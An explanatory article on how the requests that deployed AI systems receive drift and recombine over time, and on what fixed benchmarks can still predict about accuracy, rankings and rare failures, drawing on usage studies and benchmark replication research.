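# Changing and recombined inputs in deployed AI systems, and what fixed test suites miss

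## What a test suite samples and what a deployed system receives

A test suite is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators reuse unchanged to measure AI systems. Public test suites are usually called benchmarks. According to *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, researchers have traditionally used benchmarks to compare methods and as an imperfect model of the real world. The second use matters most to anyone who deploys a system. If a system completes 90% of the tasks in a suite correctly, its developer would like to conclude that it will handle about 90% of its users' requests correctly.

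A deployed system receives a different set of tasks from the one in its test suite. The deployment distribution is the mix of requests a system receives in use over a stated period, with some kinds common and others rare. The suite stays the same once it is finished, while the deployment distribution changes as people find new uses for the system. Correct answers can change too, for instance when a law is amended or a new person takes office. Drift is change over time in either the requests or the correct answers. Users also ask for familiar things in unfamiliar combinations, while a suite may test each thing only on its own.

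### A score as an estimate

Suppose a test suite gives a system 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and the score is the average over all items. A developer wants to know the system's expected performance, which is its average over all the requests it will receive, with each kind of request counted as often as it occurs. The score is a good estimate of expected performance only if the test items are independent draws from the same distribution as those requests. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, point out that the usual random split of data into training and test portions relies on this assumption.

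When the condition holds, the score differs from the true value only by chance, and this error shrinks as the suite grows. For a score p on n items, the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 2√(p(1−p)/n). A score of 90% on 1,000 items is therefore uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider uncertainty interval because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population, so two models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. Neither interval covers accuracy in deployment, where users may send requests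 quite unlike the benchmark's questions, and adding more questions of the same kind does not close that gap.

### The NIST handwriting data

An early, well-documented case of test data failing to represent later inputs involved handwritten digits. In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau asked NIST for data to compare programs that read handwriting. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, recounts that NIST collected samples from thousands of the Bureau's field staff, and then from 500 high-school students in Maryland as a challenging test from a new population. Twenty-six organizations entered 46 classifiers. The students' digits were significantly harder. Thomas and colleagues note that systems with less than 1% error on held-out digits from the Census staff did substantially worse on the official test, which used the students' digits.

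The low error rates were good estimates for one group of writers but poor estimates for the other. Differences between the writers may not explain the whole gap, because NIST, according to Wagstaff, used different methods to cut the digits out of the two groups' forms.

LeCun, Cortes and Burges argued in *The MNIST Database* that sensible conclusions about learning methods should not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing. They therefore mixed the two collections, one written by Census staff and the other by students. The MNIST training set has 30,000 digits from each group and the public test set has 5,000 from each, with no writer appearing in both sets. Mixing restored the match between training and test data, but it also changed the population that the test set represents. MNIST became a standard benchmark for decades. Its scores estimate accuracy on an even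 mixture of digits from Census staff and students, so an office that received only students' forms should expect a higher error rate than the one measured on MNIST.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Write x for an input and y for the correct output. The joint distribution of the two is

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x),

where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y|x) is how likely each output is to be the correct one for that input. A score carries over to deployment without correction if both factors stay the same. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution, and complain that the field had several names for the same change and the same name for several changes.

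Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays fixed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons. The pictures look different, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat". The students' handwriting was also a change of this type.

Label shift is easier to see when the same joint distribution is written as P(y) P(x|y). The frequency of each correct output, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each output, P(x|y), stays the same. In winter a larger share of a doctor's patients have influenza, but influenza produces the same symptoms as it did in summer. A patient with a cough is therefore more likely to have influenza, and a program that learned from summer patients will underestimate that probability.

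Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now has a different correct output. For example, the question "Who is the prime minister?" has a new answer after a change of government. Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer the name "concept shift" and use it only when P(x) stays constant. Researchers who study data streams commonly apply "concept drift" to any change, according to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020). The narrow sense is more useful for test suites because only a change in what counts as correct makes an old answer key wrong.

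P(x) and P(y|x) can also change together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such cases were rarer than the others and impossible to solve at the time. They are not unusual for a general-purpose assistant, because a new event brings both new questions and new answers to old ones.

### Recombination

A request has many features, such as its language, length and type of task. Recombination changes the joint distribution of these features while leaving each one as common as before. For example, suppose half the items in a test suite are factual lookups in English and half are summaries in French, but users send lookups in French and summaries in English, in equal numbers. Half the requests are still in English and half are still lookups, so counting each feature separately shows no change, yet no request has the same combination of language and task as any item in the suite. In the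 terms above, this is a special case of covariate shift, because P(x) has changed and the correct answers have not.

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the idea by calling the parts of an example atoms and the ways of putting them together compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines familiar atoms into a new compound.

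To measure how far two sets of examples differ, they compare the frequencies p and q of each atom or compound in the two sets through the sum

C = Σ p^α q^(1−α),

which is 1 when the frequencies are identical and 0 when the sets have nothing in common. The divergence is 1 − C. They set α to 0.5 for atoms. For compounds they set it to 0.1, which makes the result depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in the training data at all, and much less on how often. In the invented case of the two languages, the atom divergence is 0 and the compound divergence is 1.

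Keysers and colleagues used compound divergence to compare training data with test data, but an evaluator could also use it to compare a test suite with a log of real requests. It would show how new the combinations in the requests are, but researchers dispute whether it would also show how hard they are. Keysers and colleagues found that all three model architectures they tested lost accuracy as compound divergence rose, and they took the divergence to be the core of the difficulty. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) instead reports that accuracy rose with compound divergence across 24 datasets, with a mean correlation of 0.94. In those datasets, a more varied training set raised the divergence and also gave the model more to learn from. A high divergence is therefore a reason to test the new combinations, but it can't be used to predict the result.

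### What reweighting can and cannot recover

Drift does not always make an old score useless. In an invented example, half of a test suite is lookups, which a system gets right 95% of the time, and half is summaries, which it gets right 85% of the time, so its score is 90%. Users then start requesting a larger share of summaries.

| Request type | Accuracy | Share of suite | Share of later use | Weight |
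|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 95% | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Summary | 85% | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |

Each request type's weight is its share of later use divided by its share of the suite. If the suite has 1,000 items, the system answered 475 lookups and 425 summaries correctly. Weighted by 0.4 and 1.6, these count as 190 and 680, for a total of 870, or 87%. Direct calculation gives the same figure (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 85% = 87%). An evaluator can therefore predict the three-point fall from the old results and a count of the new request types, without grading any new answers.

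*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) estimates how well a model will perform on new data by reweighting the old test data, much as pollsters adjust a sample that contains too few young voters. Users write simple rules that sort inputs into groups, for example by whether a sentence contains the word "not". The method compares how common the groups are in the old and new data, then reweights the old data to match. On language and image tasks, its estimates were up to three times as accurate as those of standard reweighting methods.

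Such estimates assume that the correct answers have not changed and that accuracy within each group has stayed the same. If the new summaries are of longer documents than the old ones, the 85% may no longer apply. The old suite must also contain enough examples of the inputs that have become common. If only ten of the 1,000 items had been summaries, those ten would carry 80% of the weight in the new estimate, and its standard error would be about nine percentage points.

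Suppose some users ask the system to look up a figure and write a summary around it in a single request, and the suite contains no such item. The weight for these requests would be a positive number divided by zero, and there is no old result to multiply it by. The suite score would be 90% whether the system got all of these requests right or none of them. Multiplying 95% by 85% gives a guess of about 81%, but that relies on an assumption about how errors combine, which the suite doesn't test.

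Dive into Deep Learning describes a face detector that worked well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups where the face filled the whole image, because the training set had none. Chen and colleagues' method can work around such a gap only when the missing feature does not affect accuracy, in which case the evaluator may leave it out of the grouping. Someone has to judge this from outside knowledge, because the old data contain no evidence on it.

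### Level, ranking and rare failures

People may use a score to predict three things: a system's level of accuracy, such as the 87% above; the ranking of two or more systems; and the rate of a rare but serious failure, such as giving out dangerous information. The same change in requests can affect these three differently.

A test set can still rank classifiers reliably when its error rates don't carry over to new data. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that had never been released and used them to check 25 years of published results. A standard neural network misread 0.82% of the public test digits and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones, but the ranking of classifiers remained broadly reliable. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to pairing: two classifiers tested on the same digits find mostly the same ones difficult, and only the digits on which they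 disagree affect the comparison. In their example, one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. After 50 experiments on the same test set, the uncertainty about either error rate is larger than the difference between them. But if the first classifier alone makes 40 of its errors and the second alone makes 10 of its own, the second is still better with 95% confidence, even as one of more than 4,500 comparisons.

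The hidden digits came from the same two populations as the public ones, so this was a mild test. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, claims more broadly that rankings replicate surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while accuracies do not replicate even between similar datasets.

Pairing offers no protection when the mix of requests changes and the systems have different strengths. Suppose the invented example has a second system that gets 83% of lookups and 93% of summaries right. It scores 88% on the suite, and the first system scores 90%. After use shifts toward summaries, the second system's expected accuracy is 91% and the first's is 87%. This is a ranking inversion, in which the system that scores higher on one set of tasks scores lower on another. Wagstaff found ranking inversions in real classifiers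 after assembling MNIST-style digits into US ZIP codes. A neural network misread 3.0% of the codes and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, misread 7.0%, but in the sector covering Colorado and Wyoming the network's error rate was 5% higher than the support vector machine's. Each sector has only about a hundred test codes on average, so a single reversal like this could be partly due to chance.

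Even without drift, a test suite can be too small to reveal rare failures. If a system fails once in a million requests, a suite of 1,000 items has about one chance in a thousand of showing a failure, while a service that receives ten million requests averages ten failures a day. A clean result on 1,000 items rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and the paper uses that growth to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times the tested volume. An average score on a fixed suite does not show this growth.

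### Four views of fixed tests

Researchers disagree about how much a fixed test can still predict once requests have changed. Defenders of fixed tests hold that they still rank systems correctly, even when the measured accuracies no longer apply. Thomas and colleagues argue that scores become outdated, and that evaluators should forecast future performance from a time series of results. Other researchers see recombination as the main problem and argue that performance on skills tested separately does not predict performance on tasks that combine them. Another proposal is to test each new system on recorded real requests, so that the test items come from the deployment distribution.

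## How people's use of deployed AI has changed

Researchers who disagree about fixed tests agree on the basic findings about how people use deployed AI. Between 2022 and 2026, the mix of requests to several widely used systems changed, sometimes within months. Requests also grew longer, and systems began to do more of their work through tools. Most of the evidence is about what people asked for, and much less is about how well the systems answered.

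### Bing Copilot in 2024

The most detailed record of a changing mix comes from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a consumer chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied conversations in its English-language interface from April 1 to September 30, 2024. They excluded everyone who had used Copilot between January and March, so most of the remaining people were new to it, and drew two samples. The population sample contains about 1,000 random conversations from each day, 175,061 in total. The user sample contains all 812,650 conversations from 11,905 people. A purely random draw would have included few regular users, so they picked about 250 people who had used Copilot on one day, 250 who had used it on two days, and so on up to 50 days or more.

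A language model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted each conversation into one of nine purposes. The table compares the first ten days of the period with the last ten.

| Purpose | First ten days | Last ten days | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information lookup (simple factual questions) | 62.4% | 49.2% | −13.2 |
| Information gathering (research for a task) | 12.7% | 19.2% | +6.5 |
| Text generation | 6.1% | 11.6% | +5.5 |
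| Website navigation | 5.3% | 1.7% | −3.6 |
| The other five purposes together | 13.5% | 18.3% | +4.8 |

Users also sent about 1.5 times as many messages per conversation by the end, and their sentences were about 1.5 times as long.

To test whether usage changed across the population because people learned to use the chatbot for harder things, Hicke and Tomlinson split each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Individuals changed very little. Their sentences grew by 6–10%, while the corresponding changes in the population were about three times as large. People who used Copilot on ten days or fewer showed no significant change in what they used it for.

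Usage changed mainly because new users had different habits. Among people who used Copilot on only one to four days, those who started later in the period already behaved differently from those who started in spring. A developer who tracked only users who joined in April would have missed most of the change.

The sampling may exaggerate the trend. In the first days of April the population sample contains only new users, but by September it also includes regulars who have joined since, whose tasks are more complex from the start. The comparison of light users by start date avoids this problem and shows the same trend, so the trend is not just a product of the sampling. But the sample also leaves out everyone who had used Copilot before April. If their habits were as stable as other people's, use of the service as a whole changed less than the table suggests.

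### Claude and ChatGPT from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's Economic Index is a recurring analysis of how people use its Claude models. It covers the Claude.ai chat site and the API, through which other software sends requests to the models. A classifier matches each conversation to an entry in O*NET, a US government catalogue of job tasks. "Modifying software to correct errors" was the most common task in November 2025, at 6% of Claude.ai conversations.

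*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026 edition) reported that the ten most common tasks made up 21% of Claude.ai use in January 2025, 23% in August and 24% in November. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026 edition) found that the share had fallen to 19% in a sample from February 5 to 12, 2026, below its January 2025 level.

Some of this fall came from coding work moving to the API. Computer and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, while their share of API traffic rose from 44% in August to 46% in November. By February, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produced a large share of the API traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, and the classifier labels each call as a separate task, so the measured mix depends partly on how a product divides its work. A developer who switches from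 Claude.ai to Claude Code changes both distributions, even if the programming problem is the same.

Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, with more questions about sports, home maintenance and which product to buy.

These trends sometimes reverse. Anthropic counts a conversation as directive if the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. The share of directive conversations rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. Continuing that rise in a straight line would give about 44% for November, but the actual share was 32%.

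In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,000 ChatGPT conversations, dated December 2022 to January 2026, from 300 people who requested their own chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. Over that time, the participants brought a wider range of topics to ChatGPT. Health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%) were the most common, and health came up 33% more with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5. The participants had all held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so they represent committed users only. For the wider population, Karnam and colleagues cite a large OpenAI study in which both work and non-work use grew, with non-work use growing faster.

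### Old tasks in new proportions and combinations

Use of Claude.ai became more varied, but Anthropic noted that almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample. The February sample had far fewer new tasks than the November data. People had mostly changed how often they asked for each kind of task.

Reweighting can handle this kind of change, though it could not have handled a stream of entirely new tasks. If the ten most common tasks stayed the same, their weight is 19/24, or about 0.79, and the weight of everything else is 81/76, or about 1.07. Both are close to 1, so a suite that matched the November mix would need only a small correction for February.

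The finding has two limits. The classifier must assign every conversation to an entry in a fixed catalogue of human work, so it puts a new activity under the nearest existing entry. Also, "seen before" means seen in Anthropic's own samples, so a task that counts as seen may still be missing from a test suite.

The catalogue also records little about what a task is combined with. A student who pastes twenty lines of code into a chat window and an agent that searches a large project, edits several files and runs the tests may both be modifying software to correct errors. In Keysers and colleagues' terms, these are different compounds that contain the same atom.

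In the latest edition of the index, from June 2026, Anthropic compared blog posts and articles written in Claude Code with those written in its chat product and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The requests were similar, but the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. A test suite with only conversational writing and autonomous coding tasks would cover both writing and autonomous work, but it would not include a blog post written autonomously.

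The stable list of tasks is therefore evidence that use has changed through shifting proportions and new combinations rather than many new tasks. An evaluator could make the combinations visible by subdividing the categories by prompt length or available tools. But as the categories get finer, more of them will have few or no items in the suite, and reweighting fails for those.

### Longer prompts, tools and coding agents

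The form of requests has changed along with their subject. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from developers and other users to hundreds of models made by different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses its records of billions of requests, totalling more than 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). Most of the analysis covers November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers saw only details such as the length of a request, the model used and whether the model called a tool (had other software run a search or a command), not the text itself.

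Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average reply from about 150 to 400. The share of tokens handled by reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, rose from negligible in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. The share of tokens in requests that ended in a tool call also rose.

Most of the growth in prompt length came from programming. Requests about code often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories changed little in length. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the median request is now one step in an agent-like loop. But their evidence is averages and shares of tokens, which can rise sharply while the median request stays short.

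The same caution applies to programming's growth from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% late in the year. Programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. If complete requests differ by the same ratio, half of all tokens would come from only 20–25% of requests. The 11% figure is also less certain than the later one, because OpenRouter had consistent category labels only from May 2025.

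Counting tokens also gives large customers a lot of influence over the totals. One company with a big automated job can change them even if everyone else's use stays the same. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that heavy business users may affect some of their figures. An evaluator who wants to know what most people experience should count requests or users instead.

Data on coding agents describes individual sessions in much more detail. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who had installed Entire, an open-source tool that records what a coding agent does and which lines of code it wrote. By September 2026 the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls.

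Developers asked the agent to write new code in only 12.1% of the prompts. They asked it to explain existing code more often (18.2%), and to debug (12.1%) or manage versions of the project (12.6%) about as often. Over 45% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands, such as those that list files or run a build. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

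Coding benchmarks usually give complete instructions at the start and grade the finished change to the code. A real coding session mixes explanation, editing, testing and version control, and the instructions change as the developer sees the results. A suite of isolated repairs does not test these activities together, even though each one is familiar.

Baumann and colleagues also found that "vibe coding" grew rapidly within the eight months they observed. They use the term for sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer saved to the project. These sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

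New participants may explain part of this. Between the first data release in April and the September version, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The proportion of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Agents may have improved, or developers on the newer projects may have used them differently. The participants are early adopters, about 16% of sessions come from Entire's own project, and the log omits sessions in which the developer discarded all of the agent's work.

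### Why the mix changes

New users are the best-documented cause of changes in use. They account for most of the drift in Copilot, and Anthropic reports that a rise in sign-ups from around February 2026 brought more casual users to Claude. For most of 2025, programming often made up more than 80% of the tokens that xAI's models processed on OpenRouter. In late November, when some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free, the mix suddenly broadened to include more role-play and academic questions. Aubakirova and colleagues think free access brought in many people who were not developers.

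A company can also change the mix by releasing a product, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Changes are harder to attribute to smaller features. Anthropic suggests that file creation, persistent memory and customizable workflows may have contributed to the fall in directive conversations in late 2025, but all three arrived in the same period and nobody ran an experiment to separate their effects.

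Some shifts follow the calendar. Until 2026, each edition of the Economic Index drew on about a week of data, so a holiday could look like a trend. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework between November and February to winter breaks. The June 2026 edition uses continuous samples and shows that personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions in the United States were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on April 16. An evaluator can anticipate these changes and prepare separate weights for them.

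The evidence that individual users adapt is weaker. People who had signed up for Claude a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users, and they brought more demanding tasks. Anthropic says users may have learned from experience, but notes that early adopters may have been different from the start and that people who got poor results may have left. Hicke and Tomlinson's study is a better test of learning because it followed the same people over time, and it found that their habits were mostly stable. Copilot users had 10–30% fewer distinct purposes and topics in the last quarter of their active days than in the first.

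Karnam and colleagues found the opposite among their ChatGPT users, whose topics broadened. Their data cover three years instead of six months, and the model changed several times during that period. ChatGPT's own suggestions may have contributed to the change in behaviour. It often ends a reply by suggesting what to do next, and the share of conversations in which participants followed at least one such suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o. A new model that makes different suggestions will therefore receive some different requests.

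### Why public chat logs misrepresent ordinary use

Companies rarely release their users' conversations, so outside researchers depend on public collections. The best known is WildChat. Its creators offered people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their conversations, and hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers. The version that Hicke and Tomlinson used has 4.8 million conversations from March 2023 to July 2025. Researchers train models on WildChat, build benchmarks from it, and replay its conversations to predict how often a new model will fail.

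Hicke and Tomlinson ran the same analysis on WildChat as on Copilot, and the results were very different. Even among WildChat's least active users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among Copilot's least active users. To compare the full mix of topics, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. WildChat as a whole was closer to Copilot's most active users (0.19) than to its least active ones (0.28). Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat contains too many skilled "power users", probably because of where its creators hosted it.

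Up to September 2024, information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of WildChat tasks, while it was rising on Copilot. Text generation rose in both, from 22.8% to 55.3% in WildChat. An evaluator who used WildChat to update a test suite for Copilot would have given information gathering less weight when it needed more.

After September 2024, automated traffic distorts the collection further. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations begin with the same 500 characters. By this definition, 39% of the dataset is templated, and the ten most common templates account for over 15%. One of them, which sets up a chatbot for a gaming group, appears 200,698 times. Other programs used the free access to reformat lists of ingredients or pick out names in financial text.

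Companies that sell API access need to test for automated requests because these are real use. But in WildChat, a few operators determine which templates appear and how often. Conversations that share a template are also far from independent, so 1,000 random conversations from WildChat contain less information than the usual confidence interval formula assumes.

WildChat is also a poor record of long conversations. Its conversations average 1.7 turns (a turn is one user message and its reply), compared with 6.0 in the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected. Those histories come from heavy users, but WildChat users who met the same activity requirements still averaged only 2.6. Karnam and colleagues add that people who know they are sharing their conversations may behave differently. WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled version of their IP address, so one person who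 changes networks can appear as several users.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public datasets as skewed toward casual use, which seems to contradict the finding about power users. The two claims can both be true if they compare public datasets with different products. WildChat can contain more professional work than Copilot, where about half of all tasks were simple lookups, and less than Claude, where about a third of conversations concern computing. No public log is representative of every service, so an evaluator has to compare it with the specific service being tested.

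### From changed shares to changed accuracy

In the Copilot figures, the shrinking categories lost 16.8 percentage points in total and the growing ones gained the same amount. This shift alone could have moved a system's average accuracy by at most 0.168 × 20, or about 3.4 points, if its accuracy on each of the five categories in the table stayed fixed and differed by at most 20 points between any two of them. The average could have risen rather than fallen, since the system may be more accurate on the growing categories.

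Accuracy within a category may also change, and shares don't measure that. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Among people doing the same narrowly defined task, the difference was still about 3 points. An influx of new users could therefore lower the success rate on a task even if its share stayed constant. Claude judged which conversations were successful, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

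The Copilot data show no sign of a decline. As lookups gave way to research and writing, GPT-4o-mini labelled a larger proportion of tasks as completed. That label is a weak measure, because two human annotators who applied the same definitions to WildChat conversations agreed on only 62% of them. Many of their disagreements were about conversations with no real task, such as one in which the user only says "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat the label as a sign of how concrete the user's request was, and the rise in completed tasks may mean only that people had begun to make more specific requests.

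## The view that fixed tests still rank systems correctly

If competing systems all lose accuracy on new data but keep the same ranking, a developer can still use an old suite to choose between them, but not to estimate how often the chosen system will be right. The best evidence that rankings hold comes from image classification, where researchers have compared thousands of models on old and new test data.

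### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By the late 2010s, researchers had competed for almost ten years on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs in ten classes, and on the much larger ImageNet collection. They had tuned so many models against the same test images that the scores might have become inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets from the same sources with the same procedures.

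For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two graduate students replaced the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals. They paid online workers to pick out the images that showed each class, following the original instructions closely, and kept 10,000.

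Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance could explain only about one point of the loss. The ranking of the models barely changed.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (AutoAugment) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
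| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test was roughly 1.69 times accuracy on the original test, minus 72.7 points. For Wide ResNet this formula gives 89.4%, close to the measured 89.7%. Each point gained on the old test therefore corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Recent models lost the least accuracy on the new test, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had merely fitted them to the old test images.

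Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. For each ImageNet candidate, they knew the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its class. The test set in the table has an average share of 0.73, close to the original's 0.71. They built another set from the images that workers picked most often, with an average share of 0.93, and accuracy on it was about two points higher than on the original. Two sets of correctly labelled images from the same pool gave average accuracies 14 points apart, so accuracy can depend heavily on small decisions about which images to include. On both sets, though, the models stayed close to a straight line when their accuracy was plotted against their accuracy on the original.

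### Why old and new accuracies lie on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked whether the same pattern appears when the data change more. They trained over 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour programs to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a different distribution, then plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model.

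Raw accuracies have a limited range, so a model at 97% cannot gain five points. Miller and colleagues therefore put both accuracies through the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. On this scale the points lay close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v.

Suppose, as an invented example, that u is 1 and v is −0.5.

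| Old accuracy | Probit | Probit minus 0.5 | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% |
| 98% | 2.05 | 1.55 | 94% |

All three models' scores fall by the same amount on the probit scale, but the weakest model loses 12 points and the best loses 4. If the slope u is positive, models that lie exactly on the line keep the same ranking.

Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

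Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit of accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill. The same holds on a second test set with a different μ and σ, so the two probits are also linear functions of each other. Harder images raise μ and make v negative. The derivation assumes that one number describes each classifier's skill and that all classifiers find the same images difficult. Section one's invented example, in which the ranking reverses between lookups and summaries, breaks the first assumption because each system has two separate skills.

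The assumption is close enough on many real datasets. R², the share of the variation that a line explains, was 0.996 for ImageNet and its rebuilt version, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images. The satellite models were trained on images from 2002 to 2013. Miller and colleagues tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, using accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. The evaluation age, the time between the test data and the period for which someone wants a prediction, was at least two years in this case.

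### Hardt's argument for rankings

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Statistical theory required researchers to keep test sets locked away, but they published them and reused them for years. ImageNet still supported real progress for nearly a decade. Hardt argues that progress depended on learning which of two models was better, and that these rankings carried over to other data. For example, developers could screen new designs with less compute on CIFAR-10 because its rankings largely agree with those on ImageNet.

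*ImageNot* (2024) provides an extreme case, a collection of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet in little except size. The main designs of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on these images, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. However, each design learned from the new data, and a company usually doesn't retrain a deployed model whenever its users' requests change. *ImageNot* is therefore better evidence for choosing a design than for choosing a finished system.

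Hardt is more cautious about language models. They train on different and often undisclosed data, so a weaker model may outscore a stronger one because it had more practice at the test task. He proposes giving every model the same practice before testing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that rankings on related benchmarks agreed more closely after each model had practised through reinforcement learning. Hardt also warns about suites that combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding weak models to some popular suites can change the order of the best models, so he doesn't claim that rankings on these suites are as stable as those of the ImageNet era.

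### A common factor in language-model scores

Language-model scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model one capability value and each benchmark one difficulty value. Accuracy then rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except where a benchmark is far too easy or too hard for the model. Like Recht and colleagues' account of image classification, the method treats skill as a single number.

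Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the single number reproduces most benchmark scores well. In a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models, one general component accounts for about half of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.) The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

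These correlations partly reflect the wide range of models. One benchmark in the collection covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. A developer normally chooses between models released within months of each other, and Epoch AI warns that rankings of those models may differ more between benchmarks.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the common factor. Models may have one underlying ability that governs their performance on many tasks, or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want all of them. Both would produce similar benchmark scores, but if the second explanation is right, a high general score is weak evidence about a task that no developer has worked on. Epoch AI sees slight support for the second explanation in another, much weaker component. This component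 separates Claude models, which are strong at agentic tasks, from models that do better at vision and mathematics.

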